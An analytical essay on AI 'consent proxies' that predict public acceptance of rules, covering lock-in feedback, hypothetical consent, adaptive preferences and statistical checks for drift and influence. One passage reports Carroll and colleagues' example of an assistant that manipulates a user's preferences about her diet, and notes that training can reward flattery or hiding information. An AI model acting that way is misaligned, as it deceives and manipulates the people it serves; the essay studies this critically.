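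How users' beliefs feed back into models through training is harder to observe. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this with a mathematical model, a simulation and a large collection of chat logs. They hypothesize that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs, until one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. They call this outcome lock-in.

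In the mathematical model, a group of one language model and N − 1 people tries to estimate an unknown quantity. The people don't talk to each other. In each round, every person makes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and combines it with what the language model reports. The language model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to the whole group. Each belief has a value and a degree of confidence, and more confident beliefs count for more.

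The weight that the language model gives to each person's belief is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the language model's belief is λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

The trouble starts because people treat the language model's report as independent evidence. The report already includes what they themselves believed earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. They become more confident, the language model learns from their increased confidence, and everyone counts the same evidence again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value if

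(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and always does otherwise. The expression on the left is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it travels from the people to the language model and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44. After ten trips, an early measurement counts about 38 times as much as it did at first. New measurements come in at a steady rate, so they can't keep up, and the random errors in the earliest ones decide what everybody ends up believing. With both weights at 0.08, the factor is 0.64, old evidence fades with each trip, and new measurements gradually correct the group.

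Lock-in therefore needs both feedback and too much trust. If the language model learns nothing from its users, λ₁ is 0 and the group finds the truth no matter how much people trust the model. If people give the model's report little enough weight, the feedback dies out.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since weights just above 0.1 are enough in a group of 101. But they assume that the language model's confidence rises with each person it learns from. If the model instead averages people's confidence, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and lock-in happens only if people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, saying that trust tends to shrink as groups grow.

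Unlike the town's model, the language model here starts with no slant and faithfully combines what people tell it, yet the group can still end up with a false belief. For a consent proxy, an unbiased model isn't enough to prevent this if people take its report of their own opinions as a new reason to hold them. However, the mathematics assumes a true value that the measurements reveal. There may be no true value for whether a rule is acceptable, and the nearest equivalent is what people would have thought without the language model.

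Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 AI agents and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held a belief about a topic from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted the authority, which they regarded as an expert but which had learned its beliefs from them. On all four topics, the agents' beliefs converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average belief rose from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9.

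An authority that only averaged the agents' beliefs would have left them near the middle, so something else must have pushed them to one side, perhaps the model's own bias or the way it summarises a disagreement. The researchers also set how much the agents trusted the authority. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen among agents like these, but not that people behave the same way.

### Chat logs before and after new model versions

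Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They used a language model to extract over 5 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with small clusters of related concepts joining into larger ones. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

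They measured diversity by picking pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest cluster that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that cluster has S, diversity is

D = 1 − log E[T/S] / log T

where E is the average over all pairs. Two unrelated concepts have only the whole tree in common, so S equals T. If every pair is like this, D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of a thousand.

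If models reinforce the beliefs they learn from users, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster whenever a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. The researchers tested this by checking whether the slope of the trend changed abruptly on the dates when the site switched versions. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so they shouldn't cause a sudden change on exactly those dates.

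| Test on concepts about morality, politics or religion | Result on the main measure of diversity |
|---|---|
| Conversations with GPT-4 over the whole period | Fell |
| Conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo over the whole period | Rose |
| Trend at three changes of version | Turned downwards each time |
| Effect of version changes on the most active 1% of users | Negative, but not statistically significant |

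The three version changes are the best evidence for the hypothesis, although one gave mixed results on other measures of diversity. The analysis of the most active users matters because a new version might attract different people, which would change the average without changing anyone's beliefs. All six measures fell in that analysis, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

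Qiu and colleagues say their findings partially support the hypothesis, but they are not certain why diversity dropped when new versions arrived. They consider several other explanations. Some users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but that would not easily explain the difference on moral and political concepts. Others may have switched to competitors such as Anthropic, although those companies did not release models on the same dates. Something else may have changed at about the same time, which is a common problem with this kind of test.

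A new version could also change what people type merely by answering differently. If it answers political questions at greater length, for instance, users may ask more follow-up questions about the same few subjects. The model would then influence its users without having learned from them, so the loop would not be closed. The study does not trace any user's opinion into a later model's training data.

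The measure also tracks the range of subjects users discuss rather than the positions they take. If thousands of users suddenly ask about the same election, diversity falls even if they disagree about who should win. Diversity may hardly change when users all come to accept the same rule but keep discussing a wide range of other subjects. For a consent proxy, a change in the share of people who accept a rule matters more than a change in what they write about.

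Laboratory experiments can test amplification more directly. Qiu and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot (2024) as evidence that interaction between people and AI can amplify bias, but point out that such research uses artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. When a task has a correct answer, researchers can tell whether people's judgements are becoming more biased, but they can't check opinions about a rule in this way.

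### The loop as a whole

No study appears to have tracked a consent proxy's prediction from its publication to a change in opinion, and then tracked that change's effect on the model or on a test of the prediction's accuracy. The Axios case is good evidence that simulated opinion reaches the public, and experiments with ordinary polls suggest that published figures shift opinion modestly on some issues. That opinion returns to the model through training has only been inferred from chat logs. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to observing a complete loop, but they used human polls and found no significant effect.

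A weak feedback loop would be very hard to detect. Suppose a synthetic poll overstates support for a rule by 12 points, the average size of the errors in Pew's study, and each point of overstatement raises support among people who see the poll by 0.135 points. Even if everyone in a town sees the figure, support rises by only 1.6 points. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would probably miss the change.

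Effects this small matter mainly if they accumulate. In the town with memory, even with an influence of 0.135, a model that kept overstating support by 5 points would raise actual support from 50% to nearly 57% in ten rounds. The experiments with published polls did not test whether small changes in opinion add up this way.

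## Whether approval that a system helped to produce counts as consent

Suppose a consent proxy does change people's opinions. A model predicts that 60% of a town's residents accept a rule, when only 50% would accept it without seeing the prediction. The council publishes the prediction, and after reading it, 60% of residents do accept the rule. The council adopts any rule that more than half of residents accept, so it adopts this one.

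Of every 100 residents, 50 would have accepted the rule anyway, 10 accept it because of the statement, and 40 still reject it. Other people's approval isn't consent on behalf of those 40. A majority may give the council the authority to bind them, but the argument for that is about voting and doesn't require that they agreed. The 10 who changed their minds are harder to classify because they sincerely accept the rule but would have rejected it if the council hadn't published the statement.

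### A contract that nobody signed

Before publication, the council has only a prediction. It could justify adopting the rule by arguing that most residents would agree if asked, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. John Rawls made an argument of this kind when he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they temporarily did not know their own tastes, talents and ambitions, and treated the answer as support for those principles. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

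Signing an actual contract is in itself a strong reason to hold people to it, even if they misjudged their own interests. A hypothetical contract adds nothing to whatever reasons people would have had for signing. Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player may say that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in such a hand, but that is only a way of pointing out that doing so is fair. If the second player could show that it was unfair, the appeal to his hypothetical agreement would have no force.

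The reasons for agreeing also matter. Dworkin adds that a player might have agreed only because he badly wanted a game, in which case his hypothetical agreement gives him no reason to accept the solution now. The 60% of residents predicted to approve could likewise include both people who think the rule is fair and people who would give in to avoid an argument.

Dworkin allows one kind of exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would consent. This justification holds even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions, because he was inclined to agree at the time. The transfusion is the best case for a consent proxy, and it resembles Levine and colleagues' example of a file whose owner nobody can reach. But a council can usually ask its residents, while the doctor can't ask his patient.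 The doctor's prediction also has to be right about that particular patient, and the model was wrong about 10 residents in every 100.

Contractualists can reply that they use hypothetical agreement to test which rules people have good reason to accept, without claiming that it binds anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes most modern theories this way. Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) adds that Dworkin's objection matters only for principles that seem to need consent. Few people think that the duty not to harm others applies only to those who have agreed to it. Stark argues that hypothetical consent can also survive the objection for principles that a state enforces, given a certain view of how political legitimacy relates to the duty to obey.

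By the same reasoning, a rule that forbids AI agents from deceiving people needs nobody's consent, but a rule that lets an agent open a person's private files needs that person's consent, because opening them is normally wrong without it.

The contractualist reply supports contractualism better than it supports consent proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what actual citizens would say in a survey from what better-informed or more impartial versions of them would agree to. Most contract theorists are interested in the second, but a model that predicts survey answers addresses the first. Levine and colleagues have a model imagine idealised bargainers, which is closer to what the theorists want but no closer to what the residents themselves would say. Too much idealisation can also make the answer irrelevant. If perfectly rational people had no religious beliefs, for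 example, they wouldn't bargain for religious freedom, although real people need it.

David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two values: non-alienation, which means living under arrangements that fit one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last word. A policy can fit a person's commitments and still infringe their sovereignty if the state imposes it without their actual consent. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) uses the same distinction to argue that hypothetical consent sometimes makes a moral difference. A perfectly accurate consent proxy could therefore protect residents from rules that conflict with their values, but it could not give them the last word.

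### How drift affects each kind of claim

The model in the example may have been right at its training cutoff. Suppose 60% of residents accepted the rule then, and events have since reduced unaided acceptance to 50%. If the council claims that most residents accept the rule, this change is enough to make the claim false. The cause of the change matters if the council instead claims that residents have good reason to accept the rule.

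If acceptance fell because the rule turned out to cost twice as much as expected, the reasons for accepting it have changed, and the council has to make its case again. But if acceptance fell because the mayor who proposed the rule became involved in an unrelated scandal, the reasons are the same as before. Acceptance can also stay the same when the reasons change. If the cost has doubled and nobody has reported it, a survey may still find 60% acceptance of a rule that residents no longer have good reason to accept.

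New knowledge is a less obvious case. Dworkin imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and that on Tuesday he discovers it is valuable. A court could not fairly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday, even though only his knowledge of the painting has changed. Similarly, he argues that a bet that made sense before a race may make no sense after the horse has stumbled at the first turn.

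A contractualist should therefore usually count new knowledge as a change in people's reasons. The reasons view then protects less against drift than it first seems to, because opinion often changes when people learn something. For instance, Americans' views of data centres worsened during 2026, perhaps partly because of new information about energy bills.

A sale made on Monday would still have been valid on Tuesday, even if one party had changed their mind. Unlike a prediction of consent, actual consent can remain valid after someone changes their mind, which is a practical reason to ask people even when the model is accurate.

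Officials could also abuse the contractualist view by claiming, whenever support falls, that the reasons for it haven't changed. A consent proxy that predicts only approval gives them no evidence for this claim. The Agora teaching tool does a little better, because Ravi and colleagues designed it to show the reasoning behind each position it predicts. A critic could at least check whether later events have made that reasoning out of date.

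### Sour grapes

Once residents have read the statement and said in a survey that they accept the rule, their approval is no longer hypothetical, and the doubt is now about how they came to give it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* builds on the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and persuades himself, without evidence, that they are sour. The fox's desires have adjusted, without his awareness, to what he can get, and Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. Elster considers this less compatible with autonomy than "character planning", in which people deliberately train themselves to want something else. If preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied with anything a government did, so their satisfaction would be no guide to what it should do.

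Some residents of the town may read the figure of 60%, conclude that the council will adopt the rule whatever they think, and start to find merits in it. If enough people reacted this way, almost any prediction of majority support would come true, and the council would get approval for whichever rule it asked the model about first.

Enoch argues that many supposed examples of adaptive preferences are not adaptive. A fox who knows the grapes are sweet but leaves the vineyard to eat a less appealing meal has only chosen the best option he has. His preference would be adaptive if he had convinced himself that he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could reach them. A survey could draw this distinction by asking residents whether they accept the rule and whether they would still want it if they could stop it. Those who answer yes and then no are resigned to the rule but haven't changed their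 view of it. The second question would not identify people who have fully adapted, since they would answer yes to both.

Enoch also separates adaptive preferences from preferences based on false beliefs, and the second problem is clearer here. The claim that 60% of residents accepted the rule was false when they read it. Anyone who reasoned that most of their neighbours had considered the rule and approved of it was mistaken. The figure is true by the later survey, but that doesn't make the reasoning sound, since 10 of the 60 approve only because they read the claim.

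The new approval still has some value. Hugh Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Enoch describes a teenager who wants to be a composer, realises she lacks the talent, chooses philosophy and comes to prefer it. It would be strange to tell her that her preference doesn't count. Enoch argues that autonomy is lost when injustice has caused the adaptation, as when a woman in a highly conservative society chooses to go hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. On that account, the council has to find out what changed the 10 residents' minds before subtracting them from the total.

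### Opinions changed by reasons

Deliberative democrats object to treating unaided opinion as the standard. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should help people deliberate. It draws on a tradition, including Jürgen Habermas, in which legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. It also draws on work by James Fishkin and others on deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of people discusses an issue with trained facilitators. Participants typically learn more and move towards more moderate and considered positions. Enríquez and colleagues attribute this to hearing different views and having to justify one's own, not to pressure to conform.

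On this view, the 50% who would accept the rule unaided may be giving only a first reaction, while the 10 who changed their minds may have thought about it harder than anybody else. Unaided opinion is also hard to define. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that "public opinion" means both the beliefs people hold and the context-dependent answers they give to imperfect surveys. Family, newspapers and the wording of the question have already influenced every resident.

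However, the deliberative defence covers only changes that come about in the right way. Enríquez and colleagues warn that an AI system might manufacture consensus through persuasion, without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and creates the conditions for it to bind people. A resident who reads a percentage at home has neither given nor heard any reasons. A longer statement that includes arguments is closer to deliberation, but the Habermas Machine experiments couldn't establish whether the arguments in such statements moved people towards agreement.

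### Conditions for legitimate influence

Elster's worry may be right about some residents and the deliberative defence about others. Telling which applies requires conditions that distinguish a considered change of mind from mere adaptation, and four are worth testing on the example.

Disclosure is the most obvious requirement. Residents should know that the figure is a model's prediction, who commissioned it and how accurate such predictions have been. A useful test is whether those who changed their minds would still accept the rule if they learned that the figure had been 10 points too high. People who were convinced by an argument in the statement probably would, but those who were following their neighbours might not. Rawls similarly thought that people should be able to accept principles of justice while knowing the full justification for them. Disclosure isn't enough by itself, though.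 As Enríquez and colleagues point out, a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works. In the election experiment by Boukouras and colleagues, skewed polls still moved voters who had been warned about them.

Access to opposing reasons protects people who are responding to arguments more than people who are responding to a bare percentage. If a resident reads the best case against the rule and still accepts the rule, their change of mind doesn't depend on one-sided information. But no argument can correct a wrong percentage. Residents would need a survey of actual people for that, and the consent proxy was supposed to replace such a survey.

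A third condition is that people endorse the process afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how unreliable such endorsement can be. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. Her approval is sincere, but it results from the influence it is supposed to justify.

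People are also poor judges of whether a system has treated them fairly. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted. They also cite a study in which people felt better represented when they read comments in order from the most similar views to the most different. The residents' later endorsement would be better evidence if they gave it after learning about the model's error and after some time away from its statement.

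The last condition is that whoever influences opinion should have no stake in the result. In the example, the council may want the rule, and the model's developer benefits if a later survey seems to confirm the prediction. Carroll and colleagues note that companies build AI systems under economic incentives that often conflict with their users' well-being. But a stake doesn't automatically invalidate consent, since campaigners who want to win can still persuade people with good reasons. Influence can also be illegitimate when no one has a stake, because an impartial model could have moved the same 10 residents by making a mistake. A stake is better treated as a reason to check the other conditions more carefully.

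Whether the 10 residents' approval counts as consent therefore depends on what was in the statement. If it contained only the figure, their approval is weak evidence of consent, because the statement's main message was false and they had no chance to examine the case against the rule. If it set out arguments on both sides, and they accepted the rule because of those arguments, there is little reason to give their approval less weight than anyone else's.

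### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

Developers might hope to avoid these judgements by choosing a fixed point at which to measure what people want. Carroll and colleagues show that every choice has a cost. Ordinary models of decision-making give an AI system one unchanging reward function, which scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues instead let the score depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's own actions can change. Write R(t; θ) for how good step t looks to a person in state θ. Over H steps, a developer could add up any of these:

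Initial preferences: Σ R(t; θ₀)

Current preferences: Σ R(t; θₜ)

Final preferences: Σ R(t; θ_H)

In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so his first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100. But that exposure changes his mind, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his preferences at each step will expose him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh his first objection. Scoring every step by his final preferences is worse, since the original Bob's objection doesn't count at all.

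Following Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started without an interest in conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them, the system would maintain his belief and try to restore it if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining doesn't necessarily end it, because the person may express the same views again. A system that follows initial preferences can also change somebody for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The system will push him into it and keep him there.

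Carroll and colleagues compare eight such criteria. They suggest their approach could extend to a group's combined preferences, so the table applies five of the criteria to the council's majority rule.

| Whose opinion counts | Support for the rule | Adopt it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents before the statement | 50% | No | Ignores anything they later learn |
| Residents after the statement | 60% | Yes | Rewards any influence that works |
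| Residents at each moment | 50%, then 60% | Not at first, then yes | Later approval can outweigh early objections |
| Residents as they would be without the system | 50% | No | Gives no credit for useful information from the system |
| Residents both with and without its influence | 50% and 60% | No | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

A system that selects statements by predicted endorsement, as the Habermas Machine does, comes closest to the second row because it counts how people will feel after reading the text. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison with standard chatbot training, in which people rate answers after reading them. Such training can reward a model for flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

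The fourth row leaves out the performative effect, but opinion can still drift in response to events that would have moved it without the system. The last row simplifies Carroll and colleagues' own criterion. It allows a system to influence people only if every version of them that could result would find the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This is the safest choice for consent, but it would rule out most contested policies.

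Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe very different situations. A rise in support from 50% to 60% could mean that a town has learned about a real danger in its water or that it has panicked over a false rumour. No rule based only on the figures can distinguish these cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfect criterion, even with complete knowledge of people's preferences. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

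### Finding agreement or writing it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between using an AI system to discover consensus among positions that people have written and using it to generate a consensus statement. They think discovery supports human deliberation, while generation risks replacing it. The project by Konya and colleagues is an example of discovery, in which a ranking method revealed agreement between demographic groups that the participants hadn't noticed.

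Discovery can change opinions too. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between the parties and people's willingness to act together. They consider this legitimate because it corrects false beliefs about what others think. The council's statement fails by that standard because the model gave residents a false belief about their neighbours, whereas an accurate chart would have shown that the town was evenly split.

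The distinction is less clear in practice, because selecting and summarising comments also shape opinion. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the rule, and a system shows everyone the five comments with the broadest support. People wrote all five, but a serious objection that affects only 30 residents will probably not be among them. Enríquez and colleagues accept much of this. They cite evidence that language-model summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the comments, and they say that what a summary excludes matters as much as what it includes.

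Many systems do both, including the one Konya and colleagues used, in which GPT-4 drafted clauses from the answers. Agora is even harder to classify. Ravi and colleagues contrast it with systems that write collective statements or simulate an abstract public, but the people they interviewed never saw the students' policies.

A more useful test of consent may be whether people can trace an agreement back to those who supposedly made it. If a system has only selected comments, a resident can look up who wrote them, how many people endorsed them and which objections were left out. Pol.is, a platform that groups participants' opinions, makes this easier by publishing its clustering method, so outsiders can check how it identifies consensus and minority views. The council's figure of 60% can't be traced in this way, because 10 of those 60 percentage points represent residents who had not agreed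 to anything when the council published it.

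## How to tell drift from influence, and limit both

In Town B, 60% of residents accepted the rule after the council published the model's report, but only 50% would have accepted it without the report. The council could have found the 50% figure by withholding the report from a random half of residents and surveying both halves.

| Acceptance of the rule | At the cutoff | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
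| Residents who saw the report | 60% | 60% |
| Residents who did not | 60% | 50% |

The 10-point gap between the groups is the performative effect, and the 10-point fall in the second group is the change from all other causes. Fresh answers from real people are enough to show that a model is out of date, but measuring how much the model itself moved opinion requires a randomised comparison.

### Correcting the model with a small survey

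A council that only wants to know current opinion can keep its model and correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few real answers. Suppose the council has a digital twin of every resident, and 60% of the twins accept the rule. It surveys 400 randomly chosen residents and compares each person's answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the twin's. The estimate is

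average of all twins' answers + average of (person's answer − twin's answer)

If the 400 people's answers are 7 points lower than their twins' on average, the estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%. This works however bad the model is, but a bad model makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

√(σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n)

Here N is the number of twins, n is the number of people surveyed, σ_f is the standard deviation of the twins' answers and σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between people and their twins. With tens of thousands of twins, the first term is negligible.

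If σ_d is 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points. The council would do just as well using the 400 people's answers alone, because yes-or-no answers also have a standard deviation of about 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. If σ_d is 0.3, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from 48–58% to about 50–56%.

For yes-or-no answers, σ_d depends mostly on how often the twins match their own humans. The table keeps the average difference at −7 points.

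| Twins that match their human | σ_d | Standard error with 400 people | People needed for the same precision without twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.59 | 2.9 points | 290 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 82% | 0.42 | 2.1 points | 570 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 1.5 points | 1,050 |

Twins that match the people they model less than about three-quarters of the time make the estimate worse than the survey alone. If they matched 82% of the time, as Agora's predictions did with its interviewees' votes, adding them to the survey of 400 people would give an estimate about as good as surveying 570 people without twins.

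So far, the gains in real opinion surveys look smaller. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 people on a diet survey and on two questions from Pew's panel, about living standards and the Supreme Court. Uncorrected simulations missed the true average by 35% to 86% of its value, depending on the method, and the best corrected versions missed it by about 3% to 5%. But on the two Pew questions, combining 100 people's answers with a model's was at most as informative as surveying 106 people without a model.

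Even that required a refinement that gives the model less weight when its predictions are poor. When the model had full weight, as in the formula above, adding it always made the estimates less precise than using the 100 people alone. Krsteski and colleagues used fairly small models, so better ones might help more. They also found that a developer with few human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning.

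Two conditions of the correction matter for a consent proxy. First, the model must not have learned from the answers that developers use to check it. If the 400 twins' profiles already contained their humans' answers to this question, those twins would match perfectly and hide the errors of all the others. Second, the people surveyed and the people simulated must come from the same population, so a correction measured in January may be wrong by August.

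Repeating the survey shows how far opinion has moved. If the average difference goes from −7 to −10 points and the twins' answers stay the same, support has fallen by 3 points. But if the council surveys the same people twice, the twins' unchanged answers cancel out and add no precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that predictions help a before-and-after comparison only to the extent that the predicted changes correlate with the real ones, and a frozen model predicts no change for anybody.

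None of this reveals influence. In Town B, the correction would have been zero.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed people

To isolate the effect of publishing the 60% prediction, the council could include it in a letter about the rule to a randomly chosen half of its households, and send the rest the same letter without it. Any systematic difference in acceptance afterwards would come from the prediction.

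The experiment has to be large. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

Here σ² is the variance of people's answers, which is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split, and Δ is the effect the council wants to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 3 points, n is about 4,360.

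Halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment with stated poll figures suggests that overstating support by 12 points would raise actual support by about 1.6 points. Detecting an increase that small would take about 15,300 people per group.

A model's predictions can reduce the number of people the council has to survey, even when the experiment measures the model's own influence. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that predictions that explain half of the variation in people's answers halve that number. The predictions must use only information from before the letters went out, and the council needs them for many more people than it surveys.

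Neighbours also talk to each other, which can cause spillover. Suppose half the town receives the figure, and acceptance in that half rises by 3 points. They mention it to others, and acceptance in the other half rises by 2 points. The experiment then shows a difference of only 1 point, although acceptance across the town has risen by 2.5. If the news reaches everybody, the difference disappears, and the council may conclude that the figure had no effect even though it raised acceptance across the town.

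Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole towns, but people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. If 2% of the variation in opinion is between towns and the researchers survey 200 people in each, they need about five times as many people as they would if they randomised individuals. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes nearly 22,000 people in each group, spread across 109 towns. Randomising towns won't prevent spillover if national newspapers report the figure.

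When nobody can run an experiment, a publication threshold may substitute for one. Suppose many councils publish a prediction only if it is at least 60%. Towns with predictions of 59% and 61% should be similar in other ways, so a jump in later acceptance at 60% would suggest that publication caused it. The comparison covers only towns near the threshold, and it fails if councils adjust their predictions to reach 60%.

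Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in any of these designs. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain that when a person's description is missing details, a language model infers them using the experimental message. For example, suppose a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may answer as if the man were a serious athlete. The two versions of the man are then different people, and comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the coach.

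The same could happen if a researcher told a twin that 60% of its town accepts a rule. The model might infer that the twin lives in a more liberal town and give it other liberal opinions. Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking about something the message could not change, such as the twin's race. If the answers differ between groups given different messages, the simulated populations differ too. Adding relevant details to the description reduced the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

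### How far a system could move people

An experiment measures the effect of one message, but the same system could send many others. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of the most that a firm could change a population:

P = the largest value, over every action f the firm could take, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The average covers every person u in the population. For a consent proxy, z(u) is the person's opinion if the firm does nothing new, z_f(u) is their opinion if it takes action f, and dist is the distance between the two opinions.

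Opposite movements don't cancel out, because distances are never negative. If publishing a figure leads 5% of residents to start supporting a rule and another 5% to stop, total support stays the same, but the system's performative power is at least 10 points. The letter experiment would show no effect in this case, because it measures only the net change.

Any effect an experiment finds is a lower bound on performative power. If one letter moves support by 2 points, the power is at least 2 points, and a different letter might move it more. The measure is therefore better at showing that a system is influential than that it is harmless.

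Hardt and colleagues also prove that when performative power P is close to zero, a firm can gain little by steering people and can do little better than fit its model to existing data. A regulator could therefore use a low upper bound on P to rule out that a developer is improving the proxy's accuracy by changing opinion, but experiments supply only lower bounds.

In a theoretical model of performative power, a firm's ability to change people's behaviour through its predictions, personalised predictions increase that power, and competition between two firms with identical services can reduce it to zero. The competition result may not carry over to consent proxies, because people in the model change their behaviour to get a better prediction and can switch firms. If a town's residents see estimates from two proxies that both put acceptance of a rule at 60%, the second estimate may only make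 the first more convincing.

Outsiders can measure performative power without the firm's cooperation. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results to imitate changes to the search algorithm. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the experiments showed that consistently ranking a site lower could distort traffic at the top position by as much as 66%. Researchers could also use an extension to hide a simulated poll from some readers of a news site and then survey both groups.

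However, an experiment on individuals can estimate the effect on a whole population only if people don't influence one another. This assumption is reasonable for search, since users rarely see each other's clicks, but much less so for opinions about a local rule.

### When a proxy should expire

An expiry date obliges a council to survey people again before it relies on an old prediction. The date could depend on how wrong similar predictions have been. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, present a method for questions that have no fresh human answers. They take earlier questions that both people and the model have answered, measure the gaps between the two sets of answers, and widen the new prediction's margin of error accordingly.

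The test used ratings of how warmly Americans feel towards various groups, with gaps taken from the previous wave of the survey. Margins based on the simulated answers alone were too narrow and missed the true averages. The widened margins contained them about 85% of the time, as intended.

A developer could sort these gaps by the age of the model. Suppose 90% of past predictions were within 9 points of the truth six months after the cutoff, and within 12 points after a year. At six months, a prediction of 60% still supports a claim of majority acceptance, since the true figure is probably at least 51%. After a year, the true figure could be 48%, so the proxy should expire before then. A prediction of 75% could be used for longer.

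Expiry dates limit drift but not influence. If officials published the earlier predictions and people moved towards them, the gaps between prediction and opinion would be too small, and the expiry dates based on those gaps would be too late. The method also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, and its guarantee weakens the more they differ. Opinion can move quickly, as it did on data centres, and make a prediction wrong long before it expires.

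A proxy should also expire when its developer updates the model. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a study in which two versions of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions. No published trial seems to have tested expiry dates for consent proxies, but developers could test a proposed rule cheaply on old surveys.

### Keeping the check independent

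A council can protect its first survey by sealing the prediction until the survey is over, but later surveys are harder to protect.

The best defence against a self-confirming loop would be a validation panel, a random group of residents who agree not to see the proxy's outputs. If acceptance is 60% in the town but 50% on the panel, the model's apparent success may be due to its own influence.

But a panel of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the gap in Town B but too large to detect the much smaller effects that the poll experiments suggest. Its members will also hear about the prediction from other people, and they can't avoid a rule that the council has already adopted. Shielding them more strictly would make them less like the residents they represent and keep information from people the rule affects. Validation panels of this kind have been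 proposed but not tried.

### Warnings and penalties

Disclosure targets influence directly, but the most closely related evidence for it is mixed. In the election experiment by Boukouras and colleagues, a warning reduced the effect of skewed polls but did not eliminate it. Labels made no difference in the research on AI-generated messages that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

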